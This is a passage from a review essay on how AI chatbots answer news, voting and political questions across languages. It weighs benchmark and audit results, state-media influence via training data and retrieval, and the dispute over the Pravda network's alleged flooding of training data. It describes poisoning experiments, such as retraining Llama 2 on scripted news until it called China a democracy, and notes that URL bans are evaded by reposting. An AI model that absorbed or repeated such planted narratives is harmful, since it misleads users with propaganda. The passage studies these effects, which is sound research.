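*s* × *h* + (1 − *s*) × *e*.

If *s* is 1% and *h* is 40%, the questions that need two languages add only 0.4 percentage points to the total. The benchmark provides some evidence about *h*, for unusually difficult cases, but none about *s* or *e*. It is more useful for comparing models and finding out how they fail.

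The same caution applies to tests set within one language's web. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) contains 289 questions that experts wrote in Chinese, and excludes any whose answer appeared on the first page of results from Baidu, Bing or Google. OpenAI's Deep Research, the best system in April 2025 but now old, answered 42.9% correctly. DeepSeek-R1, also now old, scored 23.2% without web search and 7.6% with it, so the pages it found apparently lowered its accuracy.

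In *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 correctly answered 45.7% of 300 questions about Korean subjects, compared with a reported 84.4% on BrowseComp, the English test that inspired it. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of searching in Korean, because the questions are different and the Korean test allowed only ten searches per question. It also used Perplexity's search service for every model, and that service may cover Korean sites less well than a Korean search engine would. Models built in South Korea scored 10.3% at most, so being developed for Korean speakers evidently doesn't make a model good at searching the Korean web.

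Low scores can also have little to do with language. *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026) contains 423 questions that fluent speakers wrote in thirteen languages, and the best model answered 31.7% of them correctly. About 64% of the questions need evidence from video, images or other material besides plain text. An agent that reads German perfectly could still fail one German question, which requires it to find a particular moment in a video about a truck-driving game, identify the real street shown, find a bank there and read the bank's 2010 pay report.

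## Are answers less accurate when the question is not in English?

Two tests from 2026 give a better idea than very hard benchmarks of how often ordinary users get wrong answers, because they used practical questions about news and voting, and commercial models with web search switched on. In the voting test, answers were worse in Spanish than in English. In the news test, answers were clearly worse in Hindi than in English, but those in Arabic, French, Russian and Turkish were about as accurate as those in English.

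### News questions in six languages

Suzgun and colleagues tested six models over fourteen days in February 2026. Each day they took the top articles from six BBC services: the English one for the US and Canada, the French one for Africa, and the Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish ones. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of English originals. A language model turned each service's articles into 25 five-option multiple-choice questions a day about details such as dates, places or numbers. That made 350 questions per language and 2,100 in total. These are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly.

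| Model | English | French | Arabic | Russian | Turkish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 88.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 54.6 |
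| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 79.3 |

Every model did worst in Hindi. The averages for the other four languages were within 2.4 points of the English average, and two models did slightly better in Arabic and Russian than in English. The choice of model can matter more than the language. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate in Hindi than GPT-5 was in English, although Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions, which may have given it a small advantage.

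Each language had its own questions, so some of the Hindi gap comes from the subject matter. BBC Hindi ran more stories about local events, transport and education, topics on which the models were less accurate in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The good results in Arabic or Russian may likewise be due to easier questions.

The multiple-choice format also made the models look more accurate than they would be in normal use. On one day in April, the researchers asked the same questions with and without the five options, and accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% without them. GPT-5's accuracy fell 32 points in Arabic, roughly twice its average drop. That is only eight questions out of 25, but it suggests that Arabic speakers who ask open questions may get less accurate answers than the table shows.

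### Search helped less in Hindi

Suzgun and colleagues then repeated the questions with search off. GPT-5 scored about 58% in English and 60% in Hindi. Random guessing would score 20%, so the model was evidently using background knowledge and ruling out unlikely options. Search raised its score by 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi. The model did worse in Hindi only when it had to find and use web pages, which is good evidence that its command of the language wasn't the main problem. This isn't conclusive, because the Hindi questions may have been easier to guess and harder to look up.

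The wrong answers support the same conclusion. Three language models sorted all 1,497 by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the search had found nothing useful, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject that gave a different detail. Only 3.3% of the errors came from misreading the correct source. All three models agreed on just over half of the errors, so these percentages are approximate.

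Retrieval caused most of the errors in every language, including English, so the total of 71.5% doesn't explain why Hindi did worse. In Hindi, 20.7% of answers were wrong, and 38.5% of those errors came from a page that covered the subject but gave a different figure, name or date. These errors affected 8.0% of all Hindi answers, nearly twice the French rate of 4.4% (39.5% of the 11.1% that were wrong).

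### How another report changes the answer

One multiple-choice question in Arabic asked how many people the authorities had evacuated from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir because of floods in late January. BBC Arabic reported around 180,000 evacuees, about 70% of the population. GPT-5 instead found reports from a Ukrainian news agency and the English-language site Maghrebi.org, with headlines about 50,000 evacuees. It answered 50,000 in Arabic, then chose 10,000 because 50,000 was not among the options.

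The figure of 50,000 may have been correct when those reports appeared, since the number of evacuees could have grown over the following days. GPT-5 didn't invent the figure, which a reader could have confirmed by following the links. The model mistakenly treated an account of the same flood as an answer to the question about the total.

Some of the answers that counted as errors were arguably not mistakes. One question, in French, was about the land that Anta Madjiguène Ndiaye, a Senegalese woman who became a landowner in Florida, administered there from 1813. BBC Afrique gave the size as 2.02 hectares, or five acres. Grok 4 reasoned in English and consulted American sources, which described that grant and a second one of 350 acres. It chose the second and was marked wrong. BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, while English-language maritime reports put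 the share at 10% to 12%. GPT-5's answer of 10% was marked wrong, although the question didn't mention the BBC.

### Is English Wikipedia to blame?

English Wikipedia was the most cited site for Hindi questions, with only 3.1% of the citations. Suzgun and colleagues see this as a sign that search systems replace Hindi journalism with English sources, but Hindi outlets could together have supplied many more citations. English Wikipedia was also among the three most cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish questions. For Russian, it and the *Guardian* together received more than twice as many citations as the leading Russian-language outlet, yet the models did almost as well in Russian as in English. Relying on English sources doesn't lower accuracy if those sources contain the detail the user wants.

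Weak indexing of Hindi pages is a more convincing explanation for the lower accuracy in Hindi. Grok 4 cited BBC pages about eight or nine times a day in each of the other five languages but only twice a day in Hindi, where its accuracy was about ten points lower. Most of the other models rarely cited the BBC in any language, probably because the BBC restricts AI crawlers. They had to find the same details from other outlets, which is easier for a national story than for a village accident that few others covered.

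The researchers consider the BBC a favourable test because search engines index its pages well and many people trust it. Models would probably do worse on a story from a small regional newspaper, in any language. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have returned more English pages than a user in Delhi would see.

### Journalists' ratings in fourteen languages

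The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organised a wider but looser comparison, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in fourteen languages, put thirty common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They rated 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45% of them, most often with the sources, and a significant problem with accuracy in 20%.

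The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 combinations of broadcaster and language, each with about 120 answers. If the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance would typically spread the results between about 36% and 54%, so it can't explain all of the variation. But the journalists may not have been equally strict, and they asked the assistants to use their own broadcaster's pages where possible, which is easier when the broadcaster has a large, open website.

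The study's design doesn't support comparisons between languages, according to its report. The EBU (2025) nevertheless said in its press release that the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". The study found serious problems in all the languages tested, but it doesn't show that they were equally common in each. The rates did differ between assistants, with significant problems in 76% of Gemini's answers and 30% of Perplexity's.

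The clearest difference between languages was that answers in English were significantly more likely to link to at least one direct source. Georgia's public broadcaster also reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries even though it had asked for its own pages.

These results describe assistants from 2025, but the EBU was still citing them in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Chatbots don't always perform best in English. The Social Science Research Council summarises an audit by the company NewsGuard in which chatbots handled false news claims better in French and Italian than in English.

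### The same voting rules in English and Spanish

Tests that use news questions usually change the subject along with the language, but a test of American voting rules can change only the language. The correct answer in Texas is the same whether a voter asks in English or Spanish, and the same officials are responsible for it.

In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni made this comparison in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. They wrote fifteen practical questions for each of ten states. One asked when someone can register in Texas and what they need, which is almost exactly what the woman in Houston wanted to know. They put each question to six models in both languages, with search on and the location set to the state, and compared the 1,800 answers with official sources.

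The analysts counted an answer as accurate and complete only if a voter could safely act on it. 71% of the English answers met that standard, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Another 12% of the English answers and 18% of the Spanish ones were outdated or wrong. The rest were broadly correct but unclear or missing something important. The table gives the percentage of accurate and complete answers for each model.

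| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | below 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 |
| Muse Spark | 61 | 38 |

The team asked each question only once per model and language, so some of the differences may be chance. If we treat the answers as independent, the overall gap of 16 points has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so it is clearly real. The margin is much wider for a single model, with 150 answers in each language. GPT-5.5's gap of 7 points has a margin of about 8, and Grok's gap of 10 has a margin of about 11, so either gap could be much smaller than measured, or absent.

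The absolute scores are probably lower than they would be for the country as a whole. The researchers chose several states because rules there had recently changed or were in dispute. They also tested five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer versions.

### What the Spanish answers left out

About 64% of the fall in accuracy came from answers that were incomplete or unclear. Some gave no deadline. Others didn't mention that a voter without the required identification may be able to cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they check the voter's eligibility. Lists of acceptable documents or ways to register were also incomplete. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so the omissions weren't due to shorter answers.

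One of the largest gaps was on the simple question of whether people can vote by mail, which the models answered fully 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Muse Spark gave a complete Spanish answer for only one of the ten states. A difference in wording may explain a little of this gap, because the English question for Michigan also asked whether voters must request a ballot before every election and the Spanish one did not.

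Literal translation made some answers misleading even though their Spanish was grammatical. For example, answers mixed up polling places and county election offices. A voter who goes to the wrong one on election day could lose time or even the chance to vote.

An earlier test, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, put the same 25 questions about voting in Arizona to five models in English and Spanish before the 2024 election. One question was about "federal only" voters, who can vote only in federal elections because they haven't proved their citizenship. In Spanish, Llama 3 described voting in Mexico, and Claude 3 Opus suggested contacting the authorities in the user's country, giving Mexico and Venezuela as examples.

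In that test, 52% of the Spanish answers contained inaccurate information, compared with 43% of the English ones. With 125 answers in each language, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The 2026 questions named the state, which should have made it harder for a model to pick the wrong country.

### Why were the Spanish answers worse?

A shortage of Spanish sources is the least convincing explanation for the whole gap. All six models had access to much the same web, but GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points in Spanish while DeepSeek lost 23. A model that finds too little in Spanish can also read the state's English pages. The models cited a similar mix of government, commercial and non-profit sources in both languages, and government pages made up 60% of all citations.

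That doesn't rule out thinner sources altogether. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted citations by type of website, so a Spanish government page counted the same as an English one even if it was shorter or older. Poor sources do seem to explain some errors that occurred in both languages. Arizona voters have five calendar days after the election to fix a signature that doesn't match, but every model except Gemini gave an outdated deadline of five business days. Since almost every model made the same mistake, the current rule is probably hard to find. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 30% to 83%, so the better models could evidently find and explain the rules.

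Another likely cause is that the model sometimes answers without searching. Only about a third of the answers to practical questions that had no citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The researchers don't report how many of these uncited answers there were in each language. But on a separate set of misleading questions, about one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with 3% of English ones. If something similar happened with the practical questions, the model answered some Spanish speakers from its stored knowledge when it would have searched for an English speaker.

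The number and type of citations were otherwise a poor guide to accuracy. GPT-5.5 gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government pages. Gemini gave 2,648, only 38% of them to government pages, but was the second most accurate model. Suzgun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between citing sources and being right, though with six models they could have detected only a very strong one.

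Models can also leave out information they can find. In Utah, voters must write four digits from an identity document on their mail ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When asked directly about this rule, the models mentioned the signature check in ten of twelve answers. In 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, they mentioned the digits nine times and the signature check only four times. These answers include both languages, so they don't explain the gap between them, but they show that models may omit information even when it is on the web.

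De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that the Spanish gap comes mostly from omission rather than a lack of underlying knowledge. That is plausible, but they didn't give a model the same official page and ask it the same question in both languages. Without that test, we can't tell whether a missing deadline was absent from the pages the model read or the model left it out.

### How much worse are the models themselves?

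Tests without web search give some idea of how much of the problem comes from the model itself. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) asked eight models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, to judge the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. It measured accuracy using AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

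The models averaged 0.046 higher in English than in the other languages. The researchers trained a simple program to predict from the models' internal numbers whether a claim was true. In other languages, those numbers held less of the information needed to judge a claim, which accounted for 0.026 of the gap. The other 0.021 arose because the models made less use of the information they did hold (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). For the two smallest models, the gaps were 0.116 and 0.130, so using a cheap model may disadvantage speakers of other languages more than English speakers.

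Misunderstanding the question is probably a minor cause of errors for large models in major languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined errors on popular multilingual tests and found that most came from faulty logic, calculation or reasoning. The models nearly always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. But those tests mostly require a number or a multiple-choice answer, so a model can score well on them and still confuse a polling place with an election office when writing a full answer in Spanish.

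The effect of retrieval also depends on the task. In *CocoonBench*, where agents had to follow clues across several languages, neither English nor Chinese was the best question language for every model. The gap between a model's best and worst question languages reached 11.5 points. Lu and colleagues also found that when their agents had to search translated documents, they became worse at judging whether their answers were right. This makes an agent's stated confidence less reliable as a warning to users.

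## Do state-controlled media shape answers more in some languages?

A government directs the editorial line of state-controlled media such as Xinhua in China or RT in Russia, whereas independent public broadcasters such as the BBC decide for themselves what to report. A state outlet's articles can affect an answer because a model may have learned from them in training or may fetch them when someone asks a question. Readers who see a link to Xinhua can discount it, but they have no way to tell that a model learned its account of the Communist Party from Xinhua during training.

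### State media's share of each language's web

The supply of state media varies greatly between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* measures the share of pages that come from all state and public outlets, and the share of those pages that come from outlets a government controls. Multiplying the two gives the share of a language's pages that come from state-controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state and public media (%) | Of those, from state-controlled outlets (%) | State-controlled share of all pages (%) |
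|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8 | 58.5 | 10.4 |
| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0 | 95.5 | 6.7 |
| Khmer | 6.8 | 85.1 | 5.8 |
| Belarusian | 7.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Arabic | 5.3 | 83.3 | 4.4 |
| Hausa | 7.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7 | 0 | 0 |

A high share of state and public media is therefore not in itself a sign of propaganda. The label "controlled" can also mislead, because the classification behind these figures moved the US Agency for Global Media into that group in 2025. The agency funds Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur, so some of the "controlled" Uyghur pages may be hostile to the Chinese government.

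State and public media make up only 1.0% of Russian pages and a smaller share of Chinese ones, because both webs contain so much else. In English the share is about 0.2%. State-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the English pages from state and public media in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump came mostly from independent publishers blocking crawlers, not from governments publishing more.

### Chinese state text in training data

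Counting pages by address misses articles that other sites have copied. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the text itself. They ran six linked studies, five of them about China, on how state media control influences models through training data.

They began with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They compared this material, which they call state-coordinated media, with almost 190 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl.

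To compare two documents, the researchers counted how often each five-word sequence occurred in them. If sequence *i* occurs *a*ᵢ times in one document and *b*ᵢ times in the other, their similarity is

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²).

The result is 0 if the documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. Waight and colleagues treated 0.2 or more as a match, because web pages also contain menus and advertisements that dilute the copied part.

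More than 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese collection, matched state-coordinated text. The rate was much higher for pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, at 3.3% to 24.0% depending on the keyword, while pages about football and the weather stayed close to the average. Only 12% of the matching pages were on a known government or news site, so a developer who excluded those sites would miss most of the copied text.

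The matching pages outnumber those from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This exaggerates the difference because it compares copies found anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. Searching the same way for text that overlaps with Wikipedia gives a ratio of about 12 to 1.

AI companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what commercial models had memorised. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese pages, gave each model the first half of each phrase and checked how closely it reproduced the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, and did at least as well on them as on common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. This is good evidence that the models had seen the phrases in training, although the source could have been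 a blog that copied a newspaper.

### Does the training text change the answers?

In the third study, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, each on one of three sets of documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They asked the models 144 Chinese-language questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra training.

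After retraining on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. Retraining on the other two sets also made its answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one retrained on ordinary web pages answered yes, while the one retrained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

The experiment shows that scripted news can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in a commercial product. The Chinese articles came last, and later material tends to influence a model more. Companies also use far more data, in proportions they don't disclose. Still, the effect was strongest in Chinese. It also appeared in Japanese and, more weakly, in Korean, both of which share some tokens with Chinese.

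If commercial models learned from the same material, they should be more favourable to China's government when asked in Chinese. In the fourth study, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them couldn't tell which language each had come from. The assistants picked the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they picked it 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

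When a language model judged the answers, larger models showed a bigger difference. The answer to the Chinese question was more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and in 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. A fifth study found the same pattern with questions people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

A more favourable answer can still be accurate. It may, for example, describe economic growth at length and leave out arrests. A developer's choices can also influence answers more than language does. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in English as well as in Chinese.

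### Thirty-seven other countries

Chinese text might be more favorable to China regardless of state control, because people everywhere write differently about their own country. In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether the pattern follows press freedom across 37 countries. They chose languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, which excludes Spanish and Arabic but includes Nepali, Thai and Turkish. They asked four models about each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in the national language.

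The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in the national language was more favourable than the one in English. In the freest countries, Claude's answers were about equally favourable in both languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the national language. The trend disappeared when the researchers used the same languages to ask about the United States or China, so the models don't simply write more favourably in these languages. The trend remained when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for the comparison.

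This is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and their citizens may avoid criticising leaders online, so even text that no official wrote may contain little criticism. This self-censorship arguably results from state control too, but removing state outlets from the training data would not remove its effects.

Waight and colleagues write that no single piece of their evidence is decisive and that each has other possible explanations, but they argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six studies. That seems right for China, where they found the text in training data, found traces of it in commercial models and showed experimentally that it can shift answers. For the other 37 countries, they show only that the answers differ.

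Most of the commercial tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation, Chinese–English and cross-national studies with newer models, and reported on a companion website that the main results held. Every newer model was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language was −0.89. The newer models also reproduced more of the state-coordinated phrases than the older ones did.

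The same mechanism can help users. In a smaller test of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health bodies also influence models, especially in languages spoken mostly in one country. A careful health ministry that supplies much of the text on vaccines in its language may therefore improve models' answers.

### How often assistants cite state outlets

Evidence on the retrieval route comes mainly from citations. Carragher and Carley used the 2025 conversations that Yang also studied, in which people chose their own questions. They looked at people who asked in their country's national language and received citations to that country's outlets. For each group of outlets, they divided the number of citations by the number expected from its share of news traffic.

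Across 16 countries, assistants cited state-controlled outlets about as often as their popularity would predict (a ratio of 1.01), but cited commercial outlets with similar traffic far less often than predicted (0.61). Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the headline result that assistants cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as comparable commercial ones. Paywalls and crawler blocking could explain at least part of the shortfall for commercial outlets.

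| Country | Citations to its outlets | Citations to state-controlled outlets | State-controlled: actual ÷ expected | Commercial: actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,037 | 233 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| China | 689 | 158 | 1.37 | 0.59 |
| Vietnam | 625 | 16 | 3.46 | 0.57 |
| Czech Republic | 55 | 11 | 5.69 | 0.17 |
| Hungary | 55 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.51 |

Russia and China supply 58% of all citations, so the pooled figure mostly reflects those two countries. Chinese state outlets did more than twice as well as their commercial rivals, but Russian ones did only about 20% better and received fewer citations than their traffic would predict. When Carragher and Carley counted each country equally, the ratio for state-controlled outlets was above 1 in seven countries and below 1 in three, a split that could easily be chance.

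State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations to a country's press when people asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Compared with questions in English, questions in Mandarin produced 2.5 times as many citations to Chinese state outlets, and questions in Russian produced 5.3 times as many to Russian state outlets.

Some of the difference between languages may reflect what people asked. Someone writing in Russian may want to know what a minister in Moscow announced, and a state news agency is an obvious source for that, while someone writing in English may ask about the war. When five systems were given a separate set of mostly English questions, none showed a preference for state media. Carragher and Carley describe their AI results as hypotheses to be tested with better data, and the cross-language comparison needs to be repeated with translated questions.

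### Can fetched state media change an answer?

A citation doesn't show that the page influenced the answer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* tested for that influence by controlling what the models read. The researchers asked four models, including GPT-4o, about the same 251 territorial disputes as BordIRlines and gave them articles from state media. In one setup, a question in Russian came only with articles from Russian outlets. In another, it came with articles from the outlets of every country that claimed the territory.

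Articles from one country's outlets moved answers towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest when the articles came from the English-language services that governments aim at foreigners. This may be because those articles are more one-sided or because English text influences the models more. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

Mixing the claimants' state media made answers more consistent between languages, but not more accurate. Accuracy here means agreement with Wikipedia. State media lowered accuracy in eight of sixteen settings and raised it in two, while Wikipedia passages raised it in seven of eight. The models are old, and an ordinary search rarely returns only state media, so the experiment represents a bad case. It is closest to real use in languages where one government's outlets supply much of the news.

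English-language state media can also appear in answers to questions in other languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports on 300 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine, in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. About 18% cited sources tied to the Russian state. The language made little difference: such sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each for Spanish and Italian, and 9 of 60 each for French and German. Most of the state-linked sources cited in Spanish and Italian answers were in English. ChatGPT cited the same English RT article, reposted by an Azerbaijani site, in Spanish, Italian and German answers.

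The wording of the question mattered more than the language. Neutral questions led to Russian state sources 11% of the time, compared with 24% for questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. The small difference between languages doesn't contradict Carragher and Carley's results, because the Russian state doesn't dominate the news in any of these five languages.

Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots give users access to content from EU-sanctioned outlets such as RT and Sputnik, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Bans on specific web addresses are easy to evade by reposting the content elsewhere.

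State media can also appear often in answers to English questions. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from a Washington think tank that argues for tougher policies towards America's adversaries, put about 180 English questions about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. State-aligned media appeared in 57% of the answers. Much of that comes from Qatar-based Al Jazeera, which appeared for 52% of the questions. The classification that Carragher and Carley use also counts Al Jazeera as state-controlled, but a figure that combines it with fake news sites is weak evidence of how many readers met false claims.

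### False claims in Mandarin and English

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, tested eleven chatbots in Mandarin and English on ten false claims that favour China (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*). For each claim, it used a neutral question about whether the claim was true and a question that assumed it was. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33% of their Mandarin answers and 24% of their English ones.

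Each language had 220 answers, all about the same ten claims. If the answers were independent, the 9-point gap would have a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Because they share the same claims, the real uncertainty is greater, and a different ten could widen the gap or close it. Each chatbot gave 20 answers per language, so Meta AI's rise from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, the largest relative gap, is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin.

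One of the claims was that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence of this when asked in English, but confirmed the claim and cited Xinhua when asked in Mandarin. Chatbots cited Chinese-language pages from Russia's Sputnik nine times in their Mandarin answers and never cited Sputnik in their English ones.

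The subject made more difference than the language.

| Subject of the false claim | English (%) | Mandarin (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33 | 38 |
| The West | 15 | 25 |

The Mandarin figures average 31.5%, slightly less than the 33% that NewsGuard reports overall. English speakers who asked about Taiwan got false answers more often than Mandarin speakers who asked about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that few international outlets cover local Taiwanese news, so Chinese state media fill the search results. If so, there is a data void in English, which would explain why switching to English helps less for Taiwan.

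Stock phrases from Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18% of the audit's Mandarin answers and 7% of its English ones. These phrases are easier to link to the state than a vaguely favourable tone is, and the result fits what Waight and colleagues found about memorised text. But the audit can't show whether a chatbot learned a phrase in training or found it on a web page.

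NewsGuard sells data and services to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots repeat falsehoods. Its results may still be right, but they are harder to check because it keeps its full collection of claims private. It also chooses claims it knows are spreading, so the rates describe how chatbots handle those claims, not how often people get false answers about China.

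In an earlier seven-language audit, NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025), ten chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English, and better in French and Italian. They failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese. NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a failure, so these rates can't be compared with the 33% from 2026.

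State control could only partly explain the order of the languages. It fits the results for Russian and Chinese, but Spanish is the language of some twenty countries, and no single government could dominate most of their media. The good French and Italian results suggest that English speakers may see more false stories because more people write them for English speakers.

### Is the Pravda network flooding models or filling gaps?

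The most public dispute about state influence concerns the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish Kremlin-aligned stories for readers in more than 80 countries. According to research cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to flood the training data of language models than to reach people. Researchers call this tactic LLM grooming. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, removed the network's sites from their training data because of this threat.

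Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute that explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, chose obscure claims, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In their own test in April 2025, they put thirteen English prompts to each of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which produced 416 answers.

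Only 5% of the answers supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site. Those links all appeared in answers to prompts about obscure claims.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that major media had widely debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| NewsGuard's claims | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Detailed claims found mainly in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

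Nearly all of the 34 answers with links came from Copilot, and only four of the 34 used a Pravda page to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the Pravda network benefits from data voids. They argue that if it had successfully groomed the models, its pages should also have appeared in answers about well-known subjects.

That is good evidence that the network had not broadly corrupted these chatbots, but weaker evidence against a more modest version of the accusation. Someone who invents a story about a secret laboratory publishes the only pages about it, since no newspaper has covered the subject. Alyukov and colleagues accept that data voids can be artificial. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from the Global Disinformation Index, describes them as blind spots that adversaries can create and exploit. An article in Riddle, which covers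 Russian affairs, also argues that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a data void explains why a search returns a Pravda page, while the network's motives explain why the page exists. Lawfare distinguishes chatbots' accidental exposure to widely copied stories from deliberate attempts to corrupt the chatbots, but a user who gets a false answer can't tell which caused it.

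Links also provide little evidence about training, where grooming is supposed to work. In an appendix, Alyukov and colleagues explain that the chatbots determined automatically whether to search, so a false claim without a link could have come from what the model learned in training. Asking the same questions with search switched off would be a more direct test. The false claims should still appear if grooming works, but most should disappear if the cause is a data void in search results.

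Estimates of the problem vary widely because researchers choose different subjects. GDI picked subjects with little or no mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The think tank Demos studied 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian outlet under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Another 31% used the outlet's story without saying where it came from. These figures don't measure how models answer everyday questions, most of which concern subjects with plenty of coverage.

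How obscure a subject is depends on the language. Alyukov and colleagues tested only English, in which independent journalists publish more than in any other language. A story that hundreds of English-language newspapers have covered may have no independent page in Nepali or Khmer. If the data-void explanation is right, state media should influence answers more in those languages, and on less obscure subjects, even if no government is trying to manipulate a model.

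### Chatbots compared with search engines

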